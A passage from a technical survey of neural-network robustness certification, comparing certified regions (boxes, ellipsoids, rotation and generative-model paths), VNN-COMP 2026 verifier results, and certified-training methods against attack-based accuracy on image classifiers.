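Li and colleagues tested Amoeba on 2,000 images from each dataset. For a normally trained network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Amoeba's certified boxes had a geometric mean width 1.41 times that of certified boxes with equal widths. Over 784 pixels, this multiplies the volume by 1.41⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹¹⁷. Amoeba took 1.53 seconds on average, compared with 1.23 for the equal-width method.

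The widths also show where the network is weak. If a pixel has more room above its current value than below, darkening it is more dangerous than brightening it. Li and colleagues used the widths to restrict existing attacks to the pixels with the least room. On a convolutional MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's attack then needed a total change of 19.5 per image instead of 28.8, and still fooled the network every time. The restriction did not help FGSM, which left the network's accuracy at 67.95% at ε = 0.2 with or without it.

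An Amoeba box contains the FGSM endpoint if, at every pixel, the box extends at least ε in the direction FGSM moves that pixel. The largest ε that meets this condition is therefore the smallest of these widths across all pixels.

### Ellipsoids from random noise

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of the input. Suppose the noise in every pixel is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that f gives one class to at least a share p of the noisy copies, and any other class to at most a share q. The answer of g then stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of σr from x, where

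r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If there are two classes, with p = 97.7% and q = 2.3%, then r is about 2.

The method estimates p and q from thousands of random samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies to g, not f. But smoothing works with any classifier, including large ImageNet networks that other certification methods cannot handle.

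Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, gave each pixel its own noise level σᵢ. Dividing every coordinate by its σᵢ turns this noise back into the standard kind, for which the certified region is a ball. In the original coordinates, that ball is an ellipsoid. With δ = z − x, it contains every z for which

√((δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²) ≤ r.

The certified ellipsoid extends further along pixels with strong noise than along pixels with weak noise. ANCER chooses the noise levels separately for each test image to maximise the ellipsoid's volume.

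The certificate for x is valid only if the classifier uses x's noise levels throughout the region, but a nearby input would normally get its own. ANCER therefore stores earlier inputs and their certified regions, so that its answers agree with the certificates it has already issued. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on the data has major drawbacks.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, proved that the same rescaling works for any noise distribution that already has a certificate in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The noise can also have a nonzero mean in each pixel, which leaves the guarantee unchanged and can raise p. Their method, UCAN, includes neural networks that choose the means and noise levels. It improved certified accuracy at large radii by up to 182.6% over earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10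 and ImageNet. This figure must be relative, for example a rise from 10% to about 28%.

FGSM changes every pixel by ε, so the ellipsoid contains its endpoint if

ε ≤ r/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_d²).

Because the ellipsoid is symmetric in each coordinate, containing one corner of the ℓ∞ ball means it contains them all, and so the whole ball. But for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, an ellipsoid with σ = 0.5 and r = 2 covers FGSM only up to ε = 0.018, or 4.6/255.

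An ellipsoid with its axes along the pixels cannot stretch towards the FGSM endpoint, because that direction involves all pixels equally. Hong and colleagues' theorem also allows tilted ellipsoids, and doubling the noise along the FGSM direction would double the budget if p and q stayed the same. But p and q would probably change, because the added noise would be in a direction where the classifier is weak. Storing an arbitrary tilt is also impractical for ImageNet, because the matrix would have 150,528² (about 23 billion) entries. Hong and colleagues therefore focus on separate noise levels for each pixel, though they mention structured matrices that need less storage.

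### Why volume is a poor comparison

Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another if its region strictly contains the other's. Often neither region contains the other, so they also compare volumes. They use a proxy radius, r·(σ₁σ₂…σ_d)^(1/d), which is proportional to the d-th root of the ellipsoid's volume. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the ellipsoid has radius r times the smallest σᵢ.

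These measures can give very different results. If all 3,072 noise levels are 1 and one drops to 0.01 while r stays the same, the proxy radius falls by only 0.15%. The FGSM budget falls by about half, and the radius of the largest ball inside the region falls by 99%.

For a linear classifier, the region with the largest volume can be the least useful against FGSM. Let the margin be m = 1 − 2x₁ − x₂ for inputs between −1 and 1, with x = (0, 0). FGSM moves x towards (1, 1), and the margin reaches zero at ε = 1/3. Each region in the table is the largest of its kind on which the margin never falls below zero.

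| Region | Area | Shortest distance from x to the edge | FGSM budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack segment | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Square centred on x | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Circle centred on x | 0.628 | 0.447 | 0.316 |
| Ellipse centred on x, with axes along the inputs | 0.785 | 0.354 | 0.316 |
| Box with unequal sides | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last box runs from −1 to 0 in x₁ and from −1 to 1 in x₂. It leaves no room for x₁ to increase, because extending it in that direction would lose more area elsewhere than it added. The box therefore covers no FGSM step. The attack segment covers every safe FGSM step, even though it has no area. Amoeba also maximises volume, so its gain of 10¹¹⁷ does not imply protection against a larger FGSM step.

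Volume is also useless for regions with fewer independent directions than pixels, since their volume is always zero. These include brightening regions with at least one fixed pixel, and regions made up of all rotations or all blurred versions of an image.

### Rotation, brightness and blur

Many real changes to an image have only a few parameters. Adjusting contrast and brightness turns each pixel xᵢ into αxᵢ + β. If only β changes, the image moves along a straight segment, and if both change, it sweeps out a parallelogram. The exact methods for segments and polygons therefore apply as long as no pixel reaches its limit. The brightness segment leads to the FGSM endpoint only if the loss gradient has the same sign in every pixel.

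Rotation is harder because the image follows a curve. A rotated pixel usually falls between the positions of the original pixels, and software computes its value by interpolation, which is not linear in the angle. Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, enclose the curve with linear bounds. Their system, DeepG, handles any combination of rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing, brightness and contrast. If κ stands for the list of parameters, DeepG finds weights and constants for each pixel such that

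w·κ + b ≤ pixel value ≤ w′·κ + b′.

To find a lower bound on a pixel's value, DeepG fits a linear function at a sample of parameter values. It then computes a guaranteed limit on how far the pixel value can fall below that function between the samples, and lowers the function by that amount. In the paper's example, a fit to five angles φ between 0 and π/4 gives 1.07 − 0.9φ. DeepG finds that the pixel value falls below this function by up to 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so it subtracts 0.1 to get the final bound of 0.97 − 0.9φ. An over-approximating verifier then checks the network on all images within the bounds.

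The next table gives the share of images certified, out of those in a random sample of 100 that the network classified correctly.

| Change | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, scaling and rotation with brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |

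The CIFAR-10 network was 71.2% accurate, so the last figure corresponds to a certified accuracy of roughly 63%. In the third row, a search of 100 random transformations per image found no failures, so about two thirds of those images have neither a certificate nor a known counterexample.

Training against norm-ball attacks helped certification here. For two-pixel shifts, DeepG certified 46.5% of images for a network trained on randomly shifted images, 77.0% when training also included PGD attacks, and 20.2% with PGD training alone. Balunović and colleagues explain that the linear bounds leave some slack in every pixel, which the network has to tolerate as if it were noise.

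A set of rotated copies of an image x contains x itself but normally contains no FGSM endpoint with ε above zero. Rotation leaves evenly coloured areas almost unchanged, whereas FGSM changes every pixel in them that has a nonzero gradient by ε.

Blur can follow a straight path. A blur filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If Kx is the fully blurred image, mixing it with the original gives

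x + t(Kx − x), with t from 0 to 1.

The segment from an image x to its filtered version Kx has the single generator (Kx − x)/2. For example, in a row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, averaging the three values equally moves the middle pixel from 0.8 to 0.4 along a straight line.

In *Verification of Neural Networks against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (2024), Benedikt Brückner and Alessio Lomuscio describe box blur, sharpening and camera shake with filters that depend linearly on the strength of the effect. An extra linear layer in front of the network turns the strength into the perturbed image. Their verifier computes over-approximate bounds and splits the range of strengths when those bounds are too loose. It proved robustness on several benchmarks where a baseline method proved nothing.

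For a ReLU network, ExactLine could determine exactly whether the classification changes along the straight segment from a sharp image to its blurred version. The segment only approximates defocus, since a lens gradually going out of focus does not simply mix the two images. As with rotation, the segment does not normally end at an FGSM point, because blur leaves uniform areas unchanged.

### Paths and balls inside a generative model

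No simple formula describes closing a person's eyes or adding fog to a street. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, represent such changes with a generative model G, which turns a latent vector into an image. Their region is

{G(z + tv) : 0 ≤ t ≤ T},

where z is the latent vector of the original image, v is a direction of length 1, and T is the largest change allowed. They find the directions from the derivatives of G, and a model of high-resolution faces had about 35 independent ones. They also train G with a penalty that makes images change steadily along latent segments.

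Connecting G to the classifier gives a single network whose input region is a straight segment. If both parts are ReLU networks, ExactLine can certify the segment exactly. GenProve, the approximate method for latent segments, uses a segment between two given images, whereas Yuan and colleagues' system, GCert, uses one that follows a direction learned from many images.

GCert measured how far 100 MNIST images could rotate before a classifier changed its prediction. The average was 41.1° for a network with three fully connected layers, 72.3° for a six-layer network with convolutions, and 90.0° when that second network's training included transformed images. Each certificate took between one and four seconds. GCert also works with over-approximate verifiers, which certified the steering decisions of a driving network on 61.7% of 500 images under heavy artificial fog.

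These answers are exact only for the images that G produces. For rotations of up to 30°, GCert's range of values for each pixel averaged 0.075 wide, compared with 0.120 for DeepG. DeepG encloses every true rotation, but GCert's path may miss some, so GCert's narrower range is not necessarily a better description of the same region.

Yuan and colleagues checked thousands of sampled images and found that their angle, size or position always stayed within the range set by the ends of the segment. They also argue from the continuity of G that the segment contains all the intended images and no others. But the penalty only encourages continuity at sampled points, so training does not prove the continuity that their argument depends on.

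The region may not even contain x, because G(z) may only approximate x. Certifying the region also doesn't guarantee robustness to FGSM at any perturbation budget, since a generator trained on natural images need not reproduce the FGSM noise pattern.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn a ball of changes instead of a single direction. From pairs of original and altered images, they train a generator g that changes x according to a latent vector u. The region is

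{g(u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε}.

Randomised smoothing in the latent space then gives a probabilistic certificate. Wong and Kolter tested this on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and JPEG compression. Half of the corrupted images had latent vectors within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters within 10.2. With the strongest noise, smoothing certified 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2. The smoothing used 10,000 samples per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate.

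The experiment also supports the case for regions built from real changes. Under a radius-3.9 attack on the latent vector, a network trained on the learned region had 66.1% accuracy, while a published network trained for ℓ∞ robustness had 50.7%. Wong and Kolter caution that this is unsurprising, because a network should do best against the kind of change it was trained to resist.

They also tried to learn an ℓ∞ ball, using MNIST images with noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. The closest images they could find in the learned region differed from the noisy targets by an average error of 0.25 or more, compared with 0.11 for a region of rotations, shifts and scalings. The error for a real ℓ∞ ball is zero because it contains every such target. So even a region learned from the ball is not guaranteed to contain the FGSM endpoint.

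### Regions that contain only adversarial examples

A verifier can also prove that the margin is negative throughout a region. In example B, the margin is negative whenever the average of the two inputs lies between 0.5 and 0.9, so every point strictly inside the box from 0.5 to 0.9 in both coordinates is adversarial. This box contains the FGSM endpoint for ε = 0.7 but not the one for ε = 1. ExactLine finds a one-dimensional region of this kind when it identifies the interval of a segment on which a classifier fails.

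Dimitar Dimitrov, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues construct these regions for image classifiers in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2022). They start with a region around points that ordinary attacks have found and refine it until an over-approximate verifier can prove that the network misclassifies every image in it. One region contained about 10⁵⁷³ adversarial images. Such counts grow quickly with the number of pixels. If each of 784 pixels can take six values, there are about 10⁶¹⁰ possible images.

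One adversarial example is enough to show that a ball is unsafe, but a whole region of them also helps find more robust attacks. An image deep inside the region remains adversarial after small changes, such as added noise. Dimitrov and colleagues found that examples from their regions were more effective against randomised smoothing than the individual attacks used to build the regions. Every point in such a region is misclassified, so it can never contain a correctly classified x, and it can contain the FGSM endpoint only at a budget for which FGSM succeeds.

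### Comparing results across networks

Networks are hard to compare using a region that differs from one network to the next. Gehr and colleagues applied their line test to four MNIST networks and 20 images. The average certified lengths, in units of ε, were 0.026 for the normally trained network, 0.031 for the one trained against FGSM, 0.042 for the one whose training also used attacks on other models, and 0.209 for the one trained against PGD.

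These lengths are measured along a different line for each network because each network has its own gradient. A long certified line may therefore reflect a masked gradient or tighter zonotope bounds instead of a robust network. The PGD-trained network had the longest certified line for all 20 images, which agrees with its known resistance to stronger attacks.

Boxes and ellipsoids fitted to each input raise the same problem. Eiras and colleagues therefore also report the largest ordinary ball inside each region. ANCER also outperformed earlier smoothing methods by this measure on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for both ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls. Hong and colleagues object to relying on balls alone, because a network can also be safe on inputs outside the certified ball. Li and colleagues argue that unequal widths describe the true safe region more accurately. Both points justify reporting the fitted region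 for an individual input, but only the ball gives a common scale for ranking networks.

Certified results are easier to compare across networks when the region has fixed parameters. Rotating an image by up to 30° gives the same set of images for every network, as long as the interpolation method is the same, and so does brightening it with δ = 0.045. When a generative model defines the region, the comparison also requires the same generator. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GCert cannot certify changes that were absent from its generator's training data, but say that users can add a new kind of change with a few dozen images. Retraining the generator can also alter the existing regions, so results from before and after may cover different images.

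## Benchmarks: norm-ball certificates beside attack results

Researchers use the ℓ∞ ball to compare verifiers and training methods. A certificate on the ball rules out every attack inside it, including attacks not yet invented, but it takes far more computation than an attack does. The training that produces the best certificates also tends to lower accuracy on clean images.

### How a verifier decides a ball

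The leading verifiers compute an affine lower bound on the margin, m(z) ≥ w·z + b for every z in the ball. The minimum of this bound over the ball is w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁, by the same calculation as for a linear classifier. If that minimum is positive, the ball is safe.

To find w and b, the verifier replaces every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with a straight line. If a larger ReLU output would raise the margin, the verifier uses a line below the ReLU, which can be any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. If a larger output would lower the margin, it uses the line above the ReLU that joins (l, 0) and (u, u), where l and u are the bounds on the ReLU's input. Substituting these lines layer by layer, from the margin back to the input, gives w and b. The α-CROWN method adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

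The two-input network from the first section had the margin

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

on the unit square. The first ReLU is always on. The input of the second ranges from −1 to 1, so its upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. Substituting gives m ≥ 2 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which falls to 0 at (1, 1). The true minimum is 0.5, but a bound of 0 is not enough for a certificate.

Branch and bound resolves this by treating the ReLU's two states as separate cases. When the ReLU is on, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, and when it is off, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂. Both are at least 0.5 on the square, so the square is safe. In a larger network, the verifier drops every case with a positive lower bound on the margin and splits the rest at another ReLU. It stops when no cases remain or it finds a point with a negative margin. With k undecided ReLUs, the verifier can face 2ᵏ cases, and Koller and colleagues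 note that the running time is exponential in the worst case.

Each split also provides a constraint that can tighten the bound. Suppose the bound for the "off" case is 0.2 − (x₁ − x₂). Its minimum over the whole square is −0.8, at (1, 0), but the ReLU is on there, so that point belongs to the other case. The β-CROWN method adds β(x₁ − x₂) to the bound, with β at least 0. This term is never positive in the "off" case, so the sum is still a valid lower bound there. With β = 1, the sum equals 0.2 everywhere.

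### The 2026 verification competition

The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives each tool a set of problems, each with a network, an input region, a property and a time limit. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Thirteen tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost that year, ten of them on a machine with 32 virtual CPU cores and an A10G GPU.

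The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two methods above with further techniques. It decided 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, which is based on zonotopes, came third with 2,679.

The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

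| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
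| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of its verification problems let only one pixel value change. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

The shares in the last column are not certified accuracies, because the benchmarks exclude many easy images. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that linear bounds alone could certify. The transformer benchmark also excludes images on which PGD succeeded within 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the benchmark's proposers warn that few of these problems have counterexamples, so the benchmark may not expose false proofs.

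On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN usually found a counterexample in about a second. Most of its proofs took between 2 and 35 seconds, and the time limit was 100 seconds. These times exclude start-up.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much harder it is to find proofs than counterexamples. It runs PGD and then tries linear bounds with tuned slopes, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On CIFAR-100 it matched the winner's 33 counterexamples but proved nothing, partly because the benchmark lacked the easily proved images. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so the lack of splitting does not explain the whole difference.

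PGD does much worse when counterexamples are deliberately hidden. SoundnessBench is a set of artificial problems, some with counterexamples that its designers placed where PGD has difficulty finding them. SuperSimple found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in 60 problems.

Verifiers also return incorrect results. The organisers counted one for α,β-CROWN in the regular track and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the tools do not yet have to supply proofs that another program could check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a longer-term goal.

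One benchmark directly tests 3-SAT, the hard problem behind the complexity results, by encoding 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables each as ReLU networks. Four tools decided all of them. This is consistent with Soltanalian's theorem, which concerns worst-case networks of unlimited size.

### GeoCert and the largest safe ball

The verifiers above check one radius at a time. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, which finds the largest radius within which the network's answer stays the same.

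GeoCert starts its search in the linear region that contains x. Each wall of the region is either a ReLU switch or part of the decision boundary. GeoCert computes the distance from x to each wall, using a linear program for ℓ∞ distance or a quadratic program for ℓ2, and puts the walls in a queue with the nearest first. If the nearest wall is a ReLU switch, GeoCert adds the walls of the region on the other side to the queue. If it is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the exact radius and the search ends.

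Example A from earlier has two regions. Its margin is 1 − 0.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ − 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), with x at the origin. In the starting region the ReLU is off, and the margin reaches zero only at an ℓ∞ distance of 2.5. The ReLU turns on at a distance of 0.25, and the margin in the second region is 2.5 − 3.2x₁ + 2.8x₂. This reaches zero at a distance of 2.5/6, or about 0.417, which is therefore the radius of the largest safe ball. FGSM moves in the direction (1, 1) and does not succeed until ε reaches 2.5, six times that radius.

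GeoCert can also stop early and still certify a radius. Every point closer to x than the nearest wall in the queue is known to be safe, so in this example the search certifies a radius of 0.25 before it crosses any wall. The certified radius grows as the search proceeds.

The number of regions limits GeoCert to small networks. The method has to enter every region that comes closer to x than the decision boundary does. If 30 ReLUs can switch independently within that distance, there are 2³⁰ regions, or about a billion. Each region can have as many walls as the network has ReLUs, and finding the distance to a wall can require solving a separate optimisation problem. Branch and bound avoids much of this work because a single positive bound can rule out a huge number of regions at once.

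Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis reduce the work per region. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the radius, so GeoCert can ignore walls beyond that limit and any ReLU that provably cannot switch within it. They describe the method's worst-case performance as poor, but report tighter lower bounds than earlier methods under moderate time limits. On an attack segment, the regions form a single chain, so GeoCert's search would only need to follow ExactLine's breakpoints outwards until the margin reaches zero.

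### Training on small boxes

IBP's bound on the worst loss in the whole ball is so loose that training on it lowers accuracy a lot. Müller's *Certified Training* describes SABR, which applies interval bounds to only a small part of the ball. SABR runs an attack, puts a small box around the point it finds, keeps that box inside the ball, and trains on the IBP loss for the box.

The two-input network shows why this can be a better guide. Over the unit square, the true minimum of its margin is 0.5, but the IBP bound is −0.5. Suppose an attack leads to a box centred at (0.9, 0.5) that extends 0.1 in each direction. In this box, the first neuron lies between 1.2 and 1.6 and the second between 0.2 and 0.6, so IBP bounds the margin below by 0.3. This bound is much closer to the true minimum over the square, although the box covers only 4% of the square.

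The bound of 0.3 is valid only inside the small box. If the attack misses the weakest part of the ball, the loss can be low even though the ball is unsafe. A low SABR training loss is therefore not a certificate for the ball, and a verifier has to check the whole ball after training. De Palma and colleagues explain that better branch-and-bound verifiers made such methods attractive, because the network no longer has to be simple enough for IBP to certify.

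Comparisons between certified training methods depend heavily on tuning. *CTBench* (2025) retrained the main methods with the same schedules and certification procedure, and chose their settings carefully. Almost all of them beat their published results, and the advantage of the newer ones shrank. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned each method for many trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. It also found that earlier settings had been poor and that recent progress was smaller than people had assumed.

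### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Konstantin Kaulen used these advances to train six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, whose loss is a weighted sum of an attack loss and the IBP loss, and then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues include the results, which the competition entry describes as state of the art. The best certified accuracies are 66.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 35.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 28.4% on TinyImageNet at 1/255.

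Koller and colleagues' set-based training reached 95.9% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1. They checked each image with a single fast zonotope pass, so a complete verifier could raise that figure for the same networks but not lower it.

The next table lists these results with the earlier ones that include both an attack and a certificate. For Kaulen's networks, the fourth column is the share of images that α,β-CROWN either certified or failed to decide in time. This share is an upper bound on true robustness, assuming the verifier found a counterexample for every other image the network classified correctly. All figures are percentages.

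| Network and radius | Clean | FGSM | Stronger attack or search | Certified on the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start, CIFAR-10, 8/255 (Kim and colleagues) | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 (PGD) | at most 0.1 |
| TRADES, MNIST, 0.1 (Koller and colleagues) | – | – | 98.4 (PGD) | 0.0 |
| IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 (Koller and colleagues) | 46.5 | – | 42.1 (PGD) | 36.8 |
| SABR, CIFAR-10, 2/255 (Koller and colleagues) | 54.2 | – | 48.0 (PGD) | 40.0 |
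| Set-based, CIFAR-10, 2/255 (Koller and colleagues) | 63.9 | – | 55.2 (PGD) | 37.8 |
| IBP, CIFAR-10, 24/255 (De Palma and colleagues) | – | – | 16.7 (AutoAttack) | 16.6 |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs, CIFAR-10, 24/255 (De Palma and colleagues) | – | – | 14.4 (AutoAttack) | 0.5 |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 (Kaulen) | 83.5 | – | 72.6 (verifier) | 66.0 |
| The same, wider network | 85.4 | – | 74.6 (verifier) | 60.3 |
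| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 (Kaulen) | 57.2 | – | 36.8 (verifier) | 35.5 |
| The same, wider network | 57.7 | – | 35.9 (verifier) | 34.6 |
| MTL-IBP, TinyImageNet, 1/255 (Kaulen) | 41.2 | – | 30.2 (verifier) | 27.8 |
| The same, wider network | 41.9 | – | 32.4 (verifier) | 28.4 |

Kim and colleagues did not certify their network. The 0.1 in the last column follows from the PGD result, because certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any attack in the ball.

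The certified figures cannot be used to rank the training methods, because they come from verifiers of very different strength. Koller and colleagues used a single zonotope pass and De Palma and colleagues used interval bounds, while Kaulen allowed almost 17 minutes of branch and bound per image. SABR's 40.0% and MTL-IBP's 66.0% at the same radius also come from separately trained and tuned networks.

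### Weak attacks and loose bounds

Let A be a network's accuracy under some attack, R its true robustness on the ball and C its certified accuracy. The gap splits into two parts:

A − C = (A − R) + (R − C).

The first part arises because the attack is weak, and the second because the bounds are loose or the verifier hits a time limit. Only the total is known unless another attack or verifier narrows it.

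For Kim and colleagues' collapsed network, nearly the whole gap between FGSM accuracy and certified accuracy comes from FGSM missing adversarial examples, because even a perfect verifier could not raise certified accuracy above 0.1%.

The TRADES network on MNIST has an even larger gap, with 98.4% accuracy under PGD and 0.0% certified, but probably for the opposite reason. True robustness could lie anywhere between these figures, though the network's very large output zonotopes suggest that the bounds are loose. A complete verifier could determine which images are robust.

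Kaulen's results show how tightly complete verification can bound a network's robust accuracy. At 8/255, the standard-width CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 42.8% of test images without any attack. Another 20.4% have a counterexample in the ball, 35.5% are certified and 1.3% remain undecided. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.5% and 36.8%, and a better attack or verifier could only narrow that range.

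At 2/255, the undecided share is 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for the wider one. The wider network has lower certified accuracy (60.3% compared with 66.0%) but may be more robust, because its true robustness is between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the standard network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. Ranking the networks by certified accuracy alone would partly reflect which one is easier to verify.

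Requiring a full guarantee also lowers robustness as measured by attacks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best single-step method in Pan's comparison reached 50.5% under AutoAttack, whereas Kaulen's network cannot be more than 36.8% robust. The gap of nearly 14 points is not an exact measure of the loss, because the networks differ in architecture and AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robustness. If that bound is close to the true value, though, requiring a proof currently means losing robustness on about one image in seven.

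### What a segment column would add

The table has no figures for the attack segment. A column for them would separate two reasons why FGSM accuracy can exceed true robustness: errors on the segment before its endpoint, and errors in directions that FGSM does not try.

The existing columns already bound the new one, since segment accuracy for Kaulen's standard network at 8/255 must lie between the certified 35.5% and the clean 57.2%. A value near 37% would mean that almost every vulnerable image fails somewhere along its FGSM line, while if the value were near 57%, certifying a segment would give almost no information about whether that network is robust on the whole ball.

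The competition tools could compute this column without new algorithms. Writing each input as x + t·ε·s turns the segment into a problem with a single input, t, and an extra affine layer in front of the network. One existing competition benchmark connects an image generator to a second network that estimates a distance from the generated image. Its problems have only five inputs but networks of up to 68 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN decided 20 of the 21. The networks and properties differ too much from those in the image benchmarks to isolate the effect of dimension, but the result suggests that even large networks can be checked exactly on small regions.

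The MetaRoom benchmark replaces a path of images with a box. A camera moves or turns slightly, so the true images depend on one number. The benchmark records the lowest and highest value of each pixel along the path, and the task is to prove robustness over the resulting box of 5,376 values. The camera movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres, and α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the 100 problems. The box contains many images that no camera position would produce, just as the smallest box around an attack segment contains many images that FGSM never reaches.

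### Cost per input

An FGSM test takes one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient, then another forward pass to classify the endpoint. An exact segment check evaluates the network at every breakpoint. At the density that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured for one CIFAR-10 image, a segment with ε = 0.03 has about 350 pieces, so the check takes roughly as much work as a few hundred forward passes. The amount of work for a complete ball check is not fixed in a comparable way.

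| Check | Work or time per input | Network | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Any differentiable network | CPU or GPU |
| Exact segment, ExactLine | Often seconds | Some with more than 60,000 units | CPU |
| Exact segment, ExactLine | More than an hour | ImageNet networks with large max-pooling layers | CPU |
| Complete ball, α,β-CROWN | About 2 seconds for most proofs | ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | A10G GPU |
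| Complete ball, α,β-CROWN | 2 to 35 seconds for most proofs, undecided after 100 seconds for 20% of problems | CIFAR-100, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | A10G GPU |

On the same network and hardware, certifying a segment should normally take much less time than certifying the ball that contains it, because the segment has one dimension instead of thousands. The times in the table can't be used to compare the two because they come from different setups. ExactLine's times date from 2019 and were measured on CPUs, and some of its lines are much longer than an attack segment. The ball times come from a 2026 GPU program, and the CIFAR-100 networks had been trained in a way that made them easier to certify.

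The time needed to check a ball also varies widely from image to image. In the competition's benchmark of Kaulen's networks, α,β-CROWN proved one image safe in 2 seconds and needed 8 minutes for another. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer. Running those checks one after another would take almost 35 days.
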